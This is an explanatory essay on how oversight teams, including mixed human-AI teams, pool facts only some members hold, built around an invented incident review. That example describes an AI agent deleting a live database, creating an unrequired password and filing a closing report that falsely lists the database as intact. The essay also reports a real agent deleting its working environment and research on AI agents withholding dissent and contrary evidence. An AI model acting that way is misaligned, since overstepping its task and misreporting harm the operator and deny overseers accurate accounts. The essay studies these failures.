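# Whether mixed human and AI oversight teams pool the information only some members hold

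## Shared facts, unshared facts and the hidden-profile test

Organisations often give hard decisions to groups because the members know different things. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) gives the examples of hiring committees, juries and detectives working on a murder. The members could pool what they know, but in discussion they tend to mention and repeat facts they all know more than facts only one of them knows. Psychologists call this shared-information bias.

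The same thing can happen in an oversight team, meaning a group that checks an AI system or an organisation's conduct. Examples include a review panel that judges whether a system is fit for release, a red team that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and an incident investigation team that works out why something went wrong. Any of these teams can now bring in an AI, most likely a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it read and write ordinary language. To know whether the AI helps, one has to check separately whether a fact gets mentioned and whether it then affects the decision.

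### An invented incident review

The following invented case is small enough to work through by hand. A company uses an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer as well as write text, to look after its servers. One night the agent deletes a database that customers are using. Four investigators must choose between two explanations. The first is operator error, meaning that the employee who set the task is to blame. The second is model misbehaviour, meaning that the agent did something its task did not call for and might do it again under a more careful operator.

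| Who has the fact before the meeting | Fact | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| All four | The operator gave the agent wider permissions than company rules allow | Operator error |
| All four | The operator's instruction was vague | Operator error |
| All four | The operator skipped a compulsory check by a colleague | Operator error |
| Software engineer only | The agent opened a file that marked the database as live, and deleted the database afterwards | Model misbehaviour |
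| Security analyst only | Earlier that night the agent created an extra password that its task did not require | Model misbehaviour |
| Test lead only | In a trial with narrow permissions and clear instructions, the agent also tried to delete live data | Model misbehaviour |
| Customer manager only | The agent's closing report listed the database as intact | Model misbehaviour |

Suppose all seven facts are reliable and carry equal weight. The top three are shared facts, which every member has before the discussion starts. The other four are unshared facts (some studies call them unique or private), each of which only one member has. Every investigator arrives with three facts for operator error and one for misbehaviour, and so reasonably leans towards operator error. Together, the group has three facts for operator error and four for misbehaviour.

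This arrangement is a hidden profile, in which each member's own facts favour a wrong option, or at least fail to reveal the right one, but all the facts together favour the right one. In simple cases like this one, if *s* shared facts favour the wrong option and each of *n* members has *u* unshared facts for the right one, the profile is hidden when *u* < *s* < *n* × *u*. Here that gives 1 < 3 < 4.

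The right-hand gap determines how many unshared facts the group can leave unmentioned and still see that the better option is ahead. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) describes a board of three choosing which of two companies to buy. Three shared facts favour company B, and each director has two unshared facts in favour of company A, so the board has six facts for A and three for B. If each director mentions just one of their two unshared facts, everyone ends up with four facts for A and three for B, and the board can still choose correctly. In the invented review, the group can leave less unsaid. If three investigators speak up and the fourth stays silent, the three who spoke see a tie.

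Brodbeck and colleagues contrast the hidden profile with a manifest profile, in which each member's own facts already point to the best option. A group with a manifest profile can choose correctly by voting, however badly its members share information. With a hidden profile, a vote before discussion gives the wrong answer, and only discussion can correct it. Researchers therefore use hidden profiles to test information sharing, not to represent the average meeting. A team that fails the test may still do well on decisions where its members initially favor the best option.

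Pooling means saying unshared facts aloud and then using them in the decision. In the review, it could fail at the first step. Suppose the investigators talk for an hour about the permissions and the skipped check, which they all know about. The security analyst never mentions the extra password, perhaps because it seems like a side issue next to what everyone else is raising. If nobody else volunteers an unshared fact either, the group blames the operator after mentioning three of the seven available facts. Its information coverage, the proportion of available facts it mentions, is 43%.

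A team could also share its facts but fail to use them. Suppose all four members speak up and the minutes list all seven facts, so coverage is 100%. The engineer still thinks the extra password was probably left over from a test. The analyst thinks the closing report was a harmless glitch. Each trusts the facts that fit the explanation they came in with, and they vote for operator error as before. Someone who read only the minutes would think the review had gone well.

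Researchers test whether the spread of the facts caused the failure by adding a full-information condition, in which teams do the same task but every member gets every fact. In this example, a second team of four would receive all seven facts at the start. If teams like that usually choose misbehaviour, the task can be solved, and the first team's failure has to do with how its facts were spread. If they also choose operator error, either the task is hard even with all the facts, or people don't weigh the facts as its designer did.

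Companies face this kind of choice. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report on an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the disruption affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. Neither account includes which facts each Amazon reviewer had, so the dispute is an example of the choice but not of a failure to pool information.

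Some critics would object to the two options. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, discuss the official inquiries into an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from management's decisions and from the environment in which a company designs and runs its agents. If they are right, investigators can pool every fact and still miss the best explanation because it wasn't among the options they considered. Hidden-profile experiments can't detect this problem because the experimenter fixes the options in advance.

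### The 1985 experiment

The test goes back to Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four university students to act as a political caucus and pick the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, such as hobbies, grades and positions on dormitory rules, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A was therefore the best candidate, by which Stasser and Titus mean only that the group's information supported A most.

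In the full-information condition, every student read all three profiles. In the other conditions, each student read ten of the 16 items on each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Stasser and Titus chose the items to hide A's strengths. In their consensus condition, each student saw all four of A's negative items but only two of the eight positive ones, a different two for each member. Each student also saw all four of B's positive items but only one of the four negative ones. A conflict condition hid A's strengths in the same way but tilted two members towards B and two towards C. Stasser and Titus hoped that the disagreement would draw out more information.

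The students read their sheets, privately noted a preference, handed the sheets back and wrote down what they could remember. They then met to discuss the candidates and reach a decision, and afterwards again noted a preference and what they remembered. The researchers had warned everyone that group members might not all have the same information, so nobody had good reason to assume their own sheet was complete.

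| Condition | Groups that reached a decision | Students who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A | Students who preferred A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 18 | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Hidden profile, consensus | 21 | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Hidden profile, conflict | 17 | 21% | 12% | 17% |

Across the two hidden-profile conditions, 18% of groups chose A, the best candidate, compared with 83% of the groups that had all the information. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, list seven later studies that replicated this finding. Three of the 18 fully informed groups did not choose the best candidate, so the fair standard for a group with a hidden profile is about 83%, not 100%.

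Discussion did very little to move people toward the right choice. Across all three conditions, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who began with the most supporters or tied for the most. In the hidden-profile conditions, only seven groups chose A, and all seven had at least two members who favored A from the start. The conflict condition didn't help. Its groups chose A less often than the consensus groups, though the difference was too small to mean much.

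The step at which the groups failed is less clear, because Stasser and Titus measured what students remembered, not what they said. After discussion, students in the hidden-profile conditions remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no more of the unshared items. Stasser and Titus concluded that the unshared items had tended not to come up in discussion. That is plausible, but the recall results would have been much the same if someone had mentioned those items and the others had ignored or forgotten them.

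Later researchers looked at the two steps more directly. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, cite observations of group discussions that also suggest members often fail to communicate unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, yet only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Mentioning unshared facts therefore matters, but it isn't enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, removed the live group. Their participants first received individual information about a hiring decision and then read the record of a discussion that included every fact. Most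 of those whose own information was misleading still missed the right candidate, much as the invented review reached the wrong verdict with complete minutes.

### Four places for an AI

An AI could join the invented review in several ways, which differ in what it knows and whom it talks to.

An AI could run the meeting as a facilitator, without having any of the facts about the options. It might notice that the customer manager has hardly spoken and ask what she knows, or keep a running list of points for each explanation. It cannot bring up the closing report itself, because it does not have that information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI in this role. Groups of five chose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. The facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was instructed to make sure that everyone shared what they knew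 and to keep track of pros and cons. A facilitator like this works mainly on the saying step, though its list of pros and cons might help with the using step if people read it with an open mind.

An AI with the full record has every fact that any member has. If the investigators had all uploaded their notes beforehand, the AI could have given the count of four against three in its opening message, and nobody would have needed to remember to speak up. In an experiment, the record is complete because the researcher wrote all the facts, but a real team can't be sure that its record is complete. If the customer manager never wrote down what she saw in the closing report, the AI won't have that fact, and nothing in the record will show that it is missing.

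An AI with a partial record is closer to an ordinary colleague, because it has only some of the facts, including some that nobody else has. Suppose the company replaces its security analyst with an AI that reads the system logs. Only the AI then knows about the extra password, and the team depends on it to bring the matter up. An experiment described by the University of Mannheim compared all-human teams with teams whose AI member had all the relevant information and teams whose AI member knew about as little as the humans did. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduces *HiddenBench*, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups made up entirely of AI agents. Five of the tasks are adapted from earlier studies with people.

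Finally, an AI can advise one person in a private chat that the rest of the team doesn't see. This role can overlap with the others, since an adviser may have all, some or none of the facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI had no facts about the job candidates and wrote either to the whole group or to each member separately. An adviser that helps its user speak up could improve pooling, but a user might also tell the adviser something and feel no need to repeat it to the team.

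Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, described how a private adviser might know when to step in. They used chat records from 29 teams of five people who had investigated a fictional art theft. Each person had one clue to the culprit's identity that everyone shared and one that nobody else had, and nobody knew which was which. They then simulated an agent for each person. The agent saw only the messages that its person sent and received, and used them to estimate what each teammate believed. A gap between those estimates and the agent's own view marked a good moment for its person to speak. In the invented review, an agent of this kind might notice that nobody else seems to know about the extra password, and prompt the security analyst to mention it before the vote.

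## What the meta-analyses of human groups found, and why groups fail

By 2012 psychologists had been running hidden-profile experiments for more than 25 years, and three teams had done meta-analyses of them, combining the results of many studies into one estimate. All three found that groups favour shared facts, but they measured the preference in different ways, and their results give different impressions of how serious it is.

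### How strongly groups favour shared facts

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) covered 65 hidden-profile studies with 3,189 groups. The groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a measure of how much groups ordinarily differ from one another. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 standard deviations large. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu and colleagues also found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on group decisions among children's heart specialists, reports their finding that groups communicating by computer were as good as face-to-face groups at mentioning unshared facts and making decisions.

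Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch covered a wider range of groups, with 72 studies of 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people, including working teams that had not been given a hidden profile. Twenty-three of the studies measured the bias toward discussing shared information. The correlation between whether a fact was shared and how much it was discussed was .69, which they convert to a gap of 1.38 standard deviations. If groups treated shared and unshared facts equally, the correlation would be near zero. The bias was stronger on judgmental tasks, where a group has to agree on an answer that nobody can prove, than on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer (.86 against .62). The higher figure comes from only four studies, but it is a warning for a review panel that has to decide whether a system is "safe enough", which is a more judgmental question than which process deleted a file.

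Reimer, Reimer and Czienskowski (2010) pooled 45 effects from 20 publications in which the experimenters controlled who knew what. The groups also discussed more shared than unshared information, but this bias was smaller than expected. It was smallest when groups had only a few options and less than 30 minutes to talk. It also tended to be smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

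The gap of two standard deviations and the "smaller than expected" bias can both be right, because they were measured against different baselines. Lu and colleagues measured how far groups were from treating all facts alike. Reimer and colleagues compared groups with what chance would produce, which already favors shared facts because a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose chance alone would bring out 83% of the shared facts and 30% of the unshared ones. A group that mentions 80% and 50% has a large bias, but a smaller one than chance would produce. Measuring the gap in standard deviations adds to the contrast, since a modest gap in percentage points can be many standard deviations wide if groups vary little. The mix of tasks doesn't explain the difference. Reimer and colleagues included tasks other than hidden profiles, but those had the larger bias, so leaving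 them out would probably have lowered their estimate further.

### Whether sharing more goes with deciding better

Across 43 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of .42 between information sharing and team performance. The correlation was .50 in studies that tracked whether members brought out unshared facts, and .32 in studies of openness, meaning how broadly a team exchanged information regardless of who already had it. Squared, these correlations mean that about 25% of the difference in performance between teams goes along with bringing out unshared facts, and about 10% with openness. A lot of communication in a team that its members rate as very open can therefore help the decision less than a few facts that only one person had.

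Part of that contrast may come from the methods. Researchers often measured openness by asking team members afterwards, and they often studied unshared facts in newly formed laboratory groups. Sharing of any kind also correlated more strongly with people's ratings of performance (.51) than with objective measures such as profitability or the score in a computer simulation (.21). These are correlations, so teams may share more because they already perform well.

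Lu and colleagues compared information coverage with discussion focus, the proportion of everything said that concerns unshared facts. A team can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose the investigators in the invented incident review mention all seven facts but go over each of the three shared ones five times. Only four of their 19 mentions concern unshared facts, so focus is 21% even though coverage is complete. Another team mentions one shared fact and one unshared fact, then votes. Its focus is 50%, but five of the seven facts never came up. Lu and colleagues found that both measures were associated with better decisions, coverage more strongly. This makes sense if a fact affects the decision mostly the first time someone hears it. It also means that a long, repetitive meeting is less of a worry than a short one that leaves facts unmentioned.

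Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more when their members resembled one another (a correlation of .22) and when more members could have reached the right answer alone (.52). The teams with the most to gain from sharing therefore tended to share the least. This is the most awkward finding for oversight teams, because an organisation that puts an engineer, a lawyer and a security analyst on a panel for their different knowledge has built the kind of team whose members tend to share less.

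### Why unshared facts go unsaid

Brodbeck and colleagues combine these causes in their information asymmetries model. The first asymmetry is in how the facts are distributed before the meeting, as in a hidden profile. The others are in how people handle the facts during the meeting, and they fall into three groups: a focus on negotiating, a bias in what members discuss, and a bias in how each member evaluates what they hear. According to the model, a group can beat a simple vote only if the facts are unevenly distributed and the members still treat them evenly.

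**Sampling.** The simplest cause requires no bad motive and no faulty reasoning. Suppose each person who has a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. One person stays silent about it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people have the fact, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the fact comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each member of a group of five independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they have, a fact that all five have comes up 83% of the time, and a fact that only one has comes up 30% of the time. This gap appears even though no member prefers shared facts, because a shared fact has five chances of being mentioned and an unshared fact has one.

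In the invented review, all four unshared facts have to come up before everyone can see that the evidence favours model misbehaviour. With *p* = 0.3, the chance that all four come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Even if each investigator were 90% likely to speak up, all four would come up only 66% of the time.

Adding members makes the imbalance worse. With *p* still at 0.3, a fact known to everyone comes up 66% of the time in a group of three and 94% in a group of eight, while an unshared fact stays at 30%. This is consistent with earlier work summarized in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and gave more of their discussion to shared information, but did not necessarily bring out more unshared facts or decide better. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, found a slightly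 different pattern in online discussions with up to 32 participants. Larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings, and people in medium-sized groups did best.

Longer discussion should favour unshared facts. Brodbeck and colleagues describe how Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994) extended the sampling account by pointing out that a group gradually runs out of shared facts it hasn't yet mentioned. Suppose the group of five has two rounds of discussion, and in each round every holder again has a 30% chance of mentioning the fact.

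| Who has the fact | Comes up in round one | First comes up in round two | Has come up by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 83% | 14% | 97% |
| One member | 30% | 21% | 51% |

An unshared fact is more likely than a shared one to be first mentioned in the second round, so a group that stops after the first round misses the part of the meeting in which it would have learned the most. Reimer and colleagues' result for discussions under 30 minutes seems to conflict with this, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a given group kept talking. It compares different experiments, and those with short discussions may also have had shorter lists of facts.

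**Negotiation focus.** Groups often stop discussing early because members treat the meeting as a negotiation over whose preference wins. They say which option they like, see which one most members favor and agree on it. Brodbeck and colleagues cite an experiment by Gigone and Hastie (1993) in which groups made an average of 36 similar decisions in 56 minutes. The members combined their opinions and paid little attention to anything else. In a study of juries by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), about a third of the juries began voting early and voted often. Another third first went through the evidence and built it into a story, and the rest had no clear style.

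An example in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows why combining opinions cannot replace combining evidence. Three people judge a suspect. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three vote guilty. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't change the verdict, because all three votes are the same. Together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, but each incriminating fact influences all three votes, while each exonerating fact influences only one.

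Negotiation mostly keeps facts from being said by ending the discussion before they come up, but it can also keep the group from using facts that are said. If someone mentions a fact while the group is counting preferences, the others may take it as that person's excuse for a vote and go on counting. Brodbeck and colleagues add that this is worse when members agree at the outset, as the four investigators do.

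**Forgetting.** In most hidden-profile experiments, participants hand back their information sheets before they talk. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, tested how much of the failure comes from forgetting alone. They repeated Stasser and Titus's caucus task with economics students, but replaced the descriptions of candidates with ratings. Each positive rating of the chosen candidate earned every member a dollar, each negative one cost 50 cents, and neutral ones had no effect, so everyone agreed on what made a candidate good. All 12 groups found the best candidate when they could bring their sheets to the discussion, but only two of 18 did when they had to rely on memory. The same students did the rounds with sheets last, so practice may have helped a little, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

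Lightle and colleagues used the sampling formula to calculate how much the students needed to remember. The group can use a shared rating if any of the four members recalls it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^4, where *p* is the chance that one member recalls a given rating. It can use an unshared rating with probability *p*. With the ratings arranged as in the consensus version of the 1985 task, the best candidate comes out ahead on average only if *p* is above about 0.58. The students recalled 33%, so even an unbiased group whose members said everything they remembered would usually have picked the wrong candidate.

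Their second experiment cut the load from 16 ratings per candidate to seven. Recall rose to 85%, which should have let groups find the best candidate 78% of the time, but they did so only 35% of the time. Lightle and colleagues suggest that this happened because groups could correct only some of their members' memory errors. The students remembered about 13% of the ratings wrongly. If someone made a mistake about a shared rating, the others could correct it, and they did so in 124 of 141 cases. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared rating, because nobody else had seen it. In a hidden profile the shared information favours the wrong option, so the group's corrections restore the case for that option while errors remain in the case for the right one. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have found the best candidate 67% of the time if they had corrected unshared ratings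 at the same rate as shared ones.

This also gives groups a harmless reason to talk so much about shared facts, since people who remember the same item differently need to work out who is right. But if the security analyst in the invented review misremembers when the agent created the extra password, no one else can correct the mistake, and the group will record the wrong time.

**Deliberate withholding.** Everything so far assumes that members want the group to reach the right decision. Brodbeck and colleagues cite Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) for the possibility that people withhold facts strategically, for instance when a fact would weaken a position they have already taken. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, also question the usual assumption that group members cooperate. The customer manager, for example,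 may have told customers that their data was safe because she had read the agent's closing report. Mentioning the report would then expose her mistake.

Laboratory groups probably understate the problem of deliberate withholding, since students choosing among fictional candidates have little to lose. The meta-analytic evidence is consistent with the problem being important. Of the factors that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch related to information sharing, cooperation during discussion had the strongest correlation, at .57. However, the estimates behind that average varied widely, and most concerned how openly members shared information rather than whether they shared facts that only some of them held. A longer meeting or a better memory won't bring out a fact that a member withholds on purpose, though either might bring out one that the member never got round to mentioning.

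### Why facts that people mention go unused

**Social validation.** When one member mentions a shared fact, others can confirm it, but nobody else can confirm an unshared fact. Brodbeck and colleagues review experiments in which people rated facts more favourably when others in the group could corroborate them, whether or not they had known those facts beforehand. A separate ownership bias makes people trust the information they brought with them more than information from others. Both biases work against unshared facts, which nearly everyone in the group hears for the first time from one person.

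Some of this caution is reasonable, because a claim with two independent witnesses deserves more trust than a claim with one. But agreement adds little when all the members read the same briefing, as in most of these experiments and often at work. Four investigators who confirm that the instruction was vague may all be confirming one line in the same log. Validation also leads groups to repeat shared facts. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, people fail to correct for such repetition, so an argument may gain weight just by being repeated.

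The cause of group failure with the most direct experimental support is a bias in how each member evaluates information. People check a fact more closely when it contradicts what they already think, and so find more wrong with it. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt used this bias to explain why their participants missed the right candidate even after reading a complete record of the discussion. However, fictional colleagues in the record confirmed the facts that favoured the wrong candidate, so social validation might partly explain the result.

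In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) separated the two causes. Their students chose among three candidates for a professorship, A, B and C, of whom A was the best on the full information. Each student read a partial list of facts, stated a preference and then read the record of a discussion in which all 35 facts came up and fictional colleagues always confirmed those that favoured B. If social validation were the main force, students whose list had favoured C should have moved to B. Only 19% did, while 58% stayed with C and 23% chose A. Among students who initially preferred B, 58% also kept their preference, so the colleagues' confirmation made no visible difference to how likely students were to keep their first choice.

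A second experiment took away the discussion altogether and gave participants bullet-pointed lists.

| How participants received the information | Who decided | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One list, then a stated preference, then the other two lists | Individuals | 25% (4 of 16) |
| All three lists at once, with no earlier preference | Individuals | 78% (14 of 18) |
| One combined list with every fact | Individuals | 87% (13 of 15) |
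| One list each, then a stated preference, then discussion | Groups of three | 7% (1 of 15) |

The important comparison is between the top two rows. Both sets of people ended up with the same pages in front of them, and forgetting can't have played much part. But one set had already formed and stated a preference based on a single misleading list, and they succeeded less than a third as often as the others. The researchers had labelled that list "your information", so a sense of ownership may also have contributed.

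How much of the groups' failure does this explain? Faulmüller and colleagues imagined groups of three in which everyone learns every fact and each member still has only a 25% chance of seeing the right answer. If the majority decides, at least two members have to be right:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16%.

If one correct member can always persuade the others, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, so more than four in ten groups would fail even with perfect sharing and perfect persuasion. Under majority rule, about 16% of groups would succeed. That is not far from the real groups' 7%, so discounting alone would account for nearly all the failure.

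Those calculations rest on four correct answers from 16 people. The true rate could easily be 10% or 50%, and at 50% a majority-rule group would succeed half the time. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reach a compatible conclusion from another comparison in *Process gains in group decision making*. Real groups did better than their members' initial preferences would have predicted, but worse than they would have without faulty group processes. Lopsided sharing of information did not seem to be the most harmful of those processes.

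People who discount a fact as unimportant are also less likely to bring it up, as Brodbeck and colleagues note. The software engineer who has already decided that the operator was at fault may leave out the file that marked the database as live because it no longer seems relevant, without meaning to hide it.

### Forgetting against discounting

Lightle and colleagues seem to trace the failure to the information groups had, whereas Faulmüller and colleagues seem to trace it to how people used that information. In the Lightle memory experiment, which had seven ratings per candidate, groups kept a checklist, and 93% of them chose a candidate with the highest payoff on it, but the list was wrong. In the Faulmüller experiment, the bullet-pointed lists were complete and correct, but most people with a prior preference still chose badly.

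The most likely reason is the scoring rule. Lightle's students knew how many dollars a positive rating was worth, so they could not decide that an inconvenient one didn't count. Faulmüller's participants had to judge how much each attribute should count. One item in the first experiment was that a candidate allowed no interruptions during lectures, which someone who already likes that candidate can easily dismiss. If this explanation is right, forgetting is the main problem when there are many facts with fixed weights, and discounting is the main problem when people have to judge the weights themselves. Incident reviews and release decisions mostly require that kind of judgment, as the extra password does in the invented review.

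Prior preferences affected memory too. Students in Lightle's study recalled negative ratings of their own favourite less well than other ratings, and their memory errors tended to make it look better. So the two causes are not wholly separate, although Lightle and colleagues estimate that this bias lowered their groups' performance by only a few percentage points.

### Whether laboratory hidden profiles are too artificial

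One objection is that experimenters design hidden profiles to make groups fail. They arrange the facts so that everyone starts out wrong, put strangers together, take away their notes and never let them look anything up. At work, facts seldom divide into misleading ones that everybody has and helpful ones that only one person has. Colleagues also know who is the expert on what, and they can pause a meeting to check facts. Lightle and colleagues similarly argue that much of the failure comes from the structure of the task combined with imperfect memory, not from any deficiency in how groups talk or decide.

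They accept that managers can usually bring their papers to a meeting, but suggest that poor recall in the laboratory represents people's limited ability to process and express what they know. An investigator may have all 4,000 lines of logs on a laptop and still fail to find the line that matters while the others are talking.

Brodbeck and colleagues defend the test on different grounds, arguing that a hidden profile is the situation in which a meeting can be worthwhile by reaching a better decision than a vote would. They also report that unaided groups mostly solve between 0% and 30% of hidden profiles, across business, personnel, medical and criminal cases and with practitioners as well as students. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that the lessons carry over to group decisions in general.

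Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups that shared more information tended to perform better even on tasks without a hidden profile, with correlations of .36 and .37, though only four studies contributed to each. The correlation was highest, at .53, for hidden profiles with a demonstrably correct answer, but the margins of error overlapped. The direction of these effects seems general, while the failure rates seem specific to a hard test. A company can't conclude from those rates that 80% of its incident reviews reach the wrong verdict, because nobody knows how many of its incidents are hidden profiles.

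Brodbeck and colleagues argue that the same biases also stop members from learning new facts, even when the group decides correctly. Suppose the four investigators had suspected the agent from the start and rightly blamed it within ten minutes. The security analyst might still not have mentioned the extra password, in which case it would still work.

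## Four views of what an AI changes

Human groups fail to mention facts that only some members hold, and discount many of those they do hear. Researchers disagree about which of these failures an AI can correct and whether it introduces new ones. One view is that an AI helps by managing the discussion. Another is that it makes matters worse, because AI agents also neglect facts that only some members hold and people defer to AI advice. A third is that the effect depends on which facts the AI has, and a fourth is that an AI can get a group to mention more facts without changing its decision much.

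### The AI can manage the discussion

Córdova and colleagues begin with three obstacles to pooling. People lose track when they have to compare many facts about several options, quiet members never say what they know, and groups settle on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives. All three show up in the conversation, so a facilitator can notice them without knowing anything about the options. In the invented incident review, for example, a facilitator who knows nothing about servers can see that the customer manager hasn't spoken for ten minutes.

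Their next premise is that earlier research supports a remedy for each obstacle. A summary helps with overload, and a nudge can bring in a quiet member. When the group agrees too quickly, a devil's advocate can argue for another option, even one nobody believes in. Facilitation software could do some of this before language models, but often on a fixed schedule or by a crude rule. A language model can read the conversation, judge whether an interruption would help, and fit the wording to what people have just said. If two investigators say it was obviously the operator and nobody objects, the AI can ask what evidence would point to the agent instead, even if it doesn't know that such evidence exists.

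Córdova and colleagues see an advantage in an AI facilitator that has no facts, because an organisation can use it without handing over sensitive records and people still make the judgments. They compare it with having no facilitator, which is how most groups meet, and leave open whether it could match a trained human facilitator. They also warn that groups might come to depend on it and get worse at running their own discussions.

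How much a nudge can achieve depends on how many unshared facts the group can miss and still decide correctly. Suppose a facilitator doubles the chance that a member mentions each unshared fact, from 30% to 60%. The invented review needs all four of its unshared facts, so its chance of hearing enough rises from under 1% to 13%. The board choosing between two companies needs only four of its six unshared facts, so its chance rises from 7% to 54% if all its shared facts come up. The same facilitator could therefore look nearly useless on one task and very effective on another.

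Facilitation might also affect how people use facts. Córdova and colleagues raise the possibility that a private facilitator could repeat a colleague's fact to a member whose preference it contradicts, giving the fact some of the support that unshared facts usually lack. An AI without the facts can draw attention to a colleague's claim, but it can't confirm it.

### AI agents stay silent and people defer to them

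The case that AI makes matters worse combines claims from researchers who studied different things, and none of those cited here makes the whole case.

Li, Naito and Shirado, who introduced HiddenBench in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, argue that AI agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't said. An agent that doesn't allow for such gaps has little reason to report all its own facts or ask for anyone else's, so a group of agents agrees on whatever its members all know. In their account, the failure is in stating the facts, and agents can combine them well enough once someone has stated them.

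An agent may also see that the majority is wrong and go along with it anyway. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of this for groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose nearly every agent starts out wrong. An agent with the right answer faces a wrong majority, and with probability *c* it hides its disagreement and states the majority's answer. Having done so, it adopts that answer as its own with probability *a*. If it speaks up instead, open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ is the rate at which this moves them to the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away. The correct minority grows only if speaking up gains more than hiding loses:

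(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, which is the same as *c* < γ / (γ + *a*).

With illustrative values of γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, the gain is 0.36 and the loss is 0.20, so the right answer spreads. At 70%, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the right answer dies out. Hiding does no lasting damage if agents never come to believe what they said, because the threshold rises to 1 as *a* falls to zero. The threshold also disappears when each agent sees only one other, because a single correct statement is then enough to form the visible majority.

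The model tracks answers but not the facts behind them. Mansuri and colleagues separately claim that AI models that reason at length before answering tend to share the evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Both they and Li and colleagues studied groups of only AI agents, so applying their claims to one AI among several people assumes that it would behave similarly there.

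The claim about people comes from Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They use "unique human knowledge" to mean information that an AI can't observe or reliably infer, such as an impression from a face-to-face interview. A person with such knowledge should sometimes overrule the AI. Seeing the AI's reasoning might help by revealing what the AI has overlooked, but people also tend to take an elaborate argument as a sign that its conclusion is sound. Chen and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effect is stronger, even among people who know exactly what information the AI lacks.

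Suppose an assistant has read only the permission records and writes three paragraphs blaming the operator. The test lead knows that the agent also tried to delete live data in a trial with narrow permissions. According to Chen and colleagues, she would give her trial less weight after reading those paragraphs than if she had seen only the verdict. Their claim is about how displayed reasoning affects individuals who receive one recommendation, not about AI advice in general. They don't address whether she would mention the trial to her colleagues. Someone who discounts a fact after reading an AI's reasoning would probably also be less inclined to bring it up, as happens when people discount facts for other reasons.

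Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) argue in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* that exposure to an AI also affects how team members deal with one another, changing what they attend to and the language they share. This could draw everyone towards the topics in the AI's record, but a facilitator could use the same influence to direct attention to what the group has missed.

### The effect depends on what the AI knows

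In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) start from Brodbeck's information asymmetries model and ask how an AI would change each part of the model. They ran the experiment that the University of Mannheim described.

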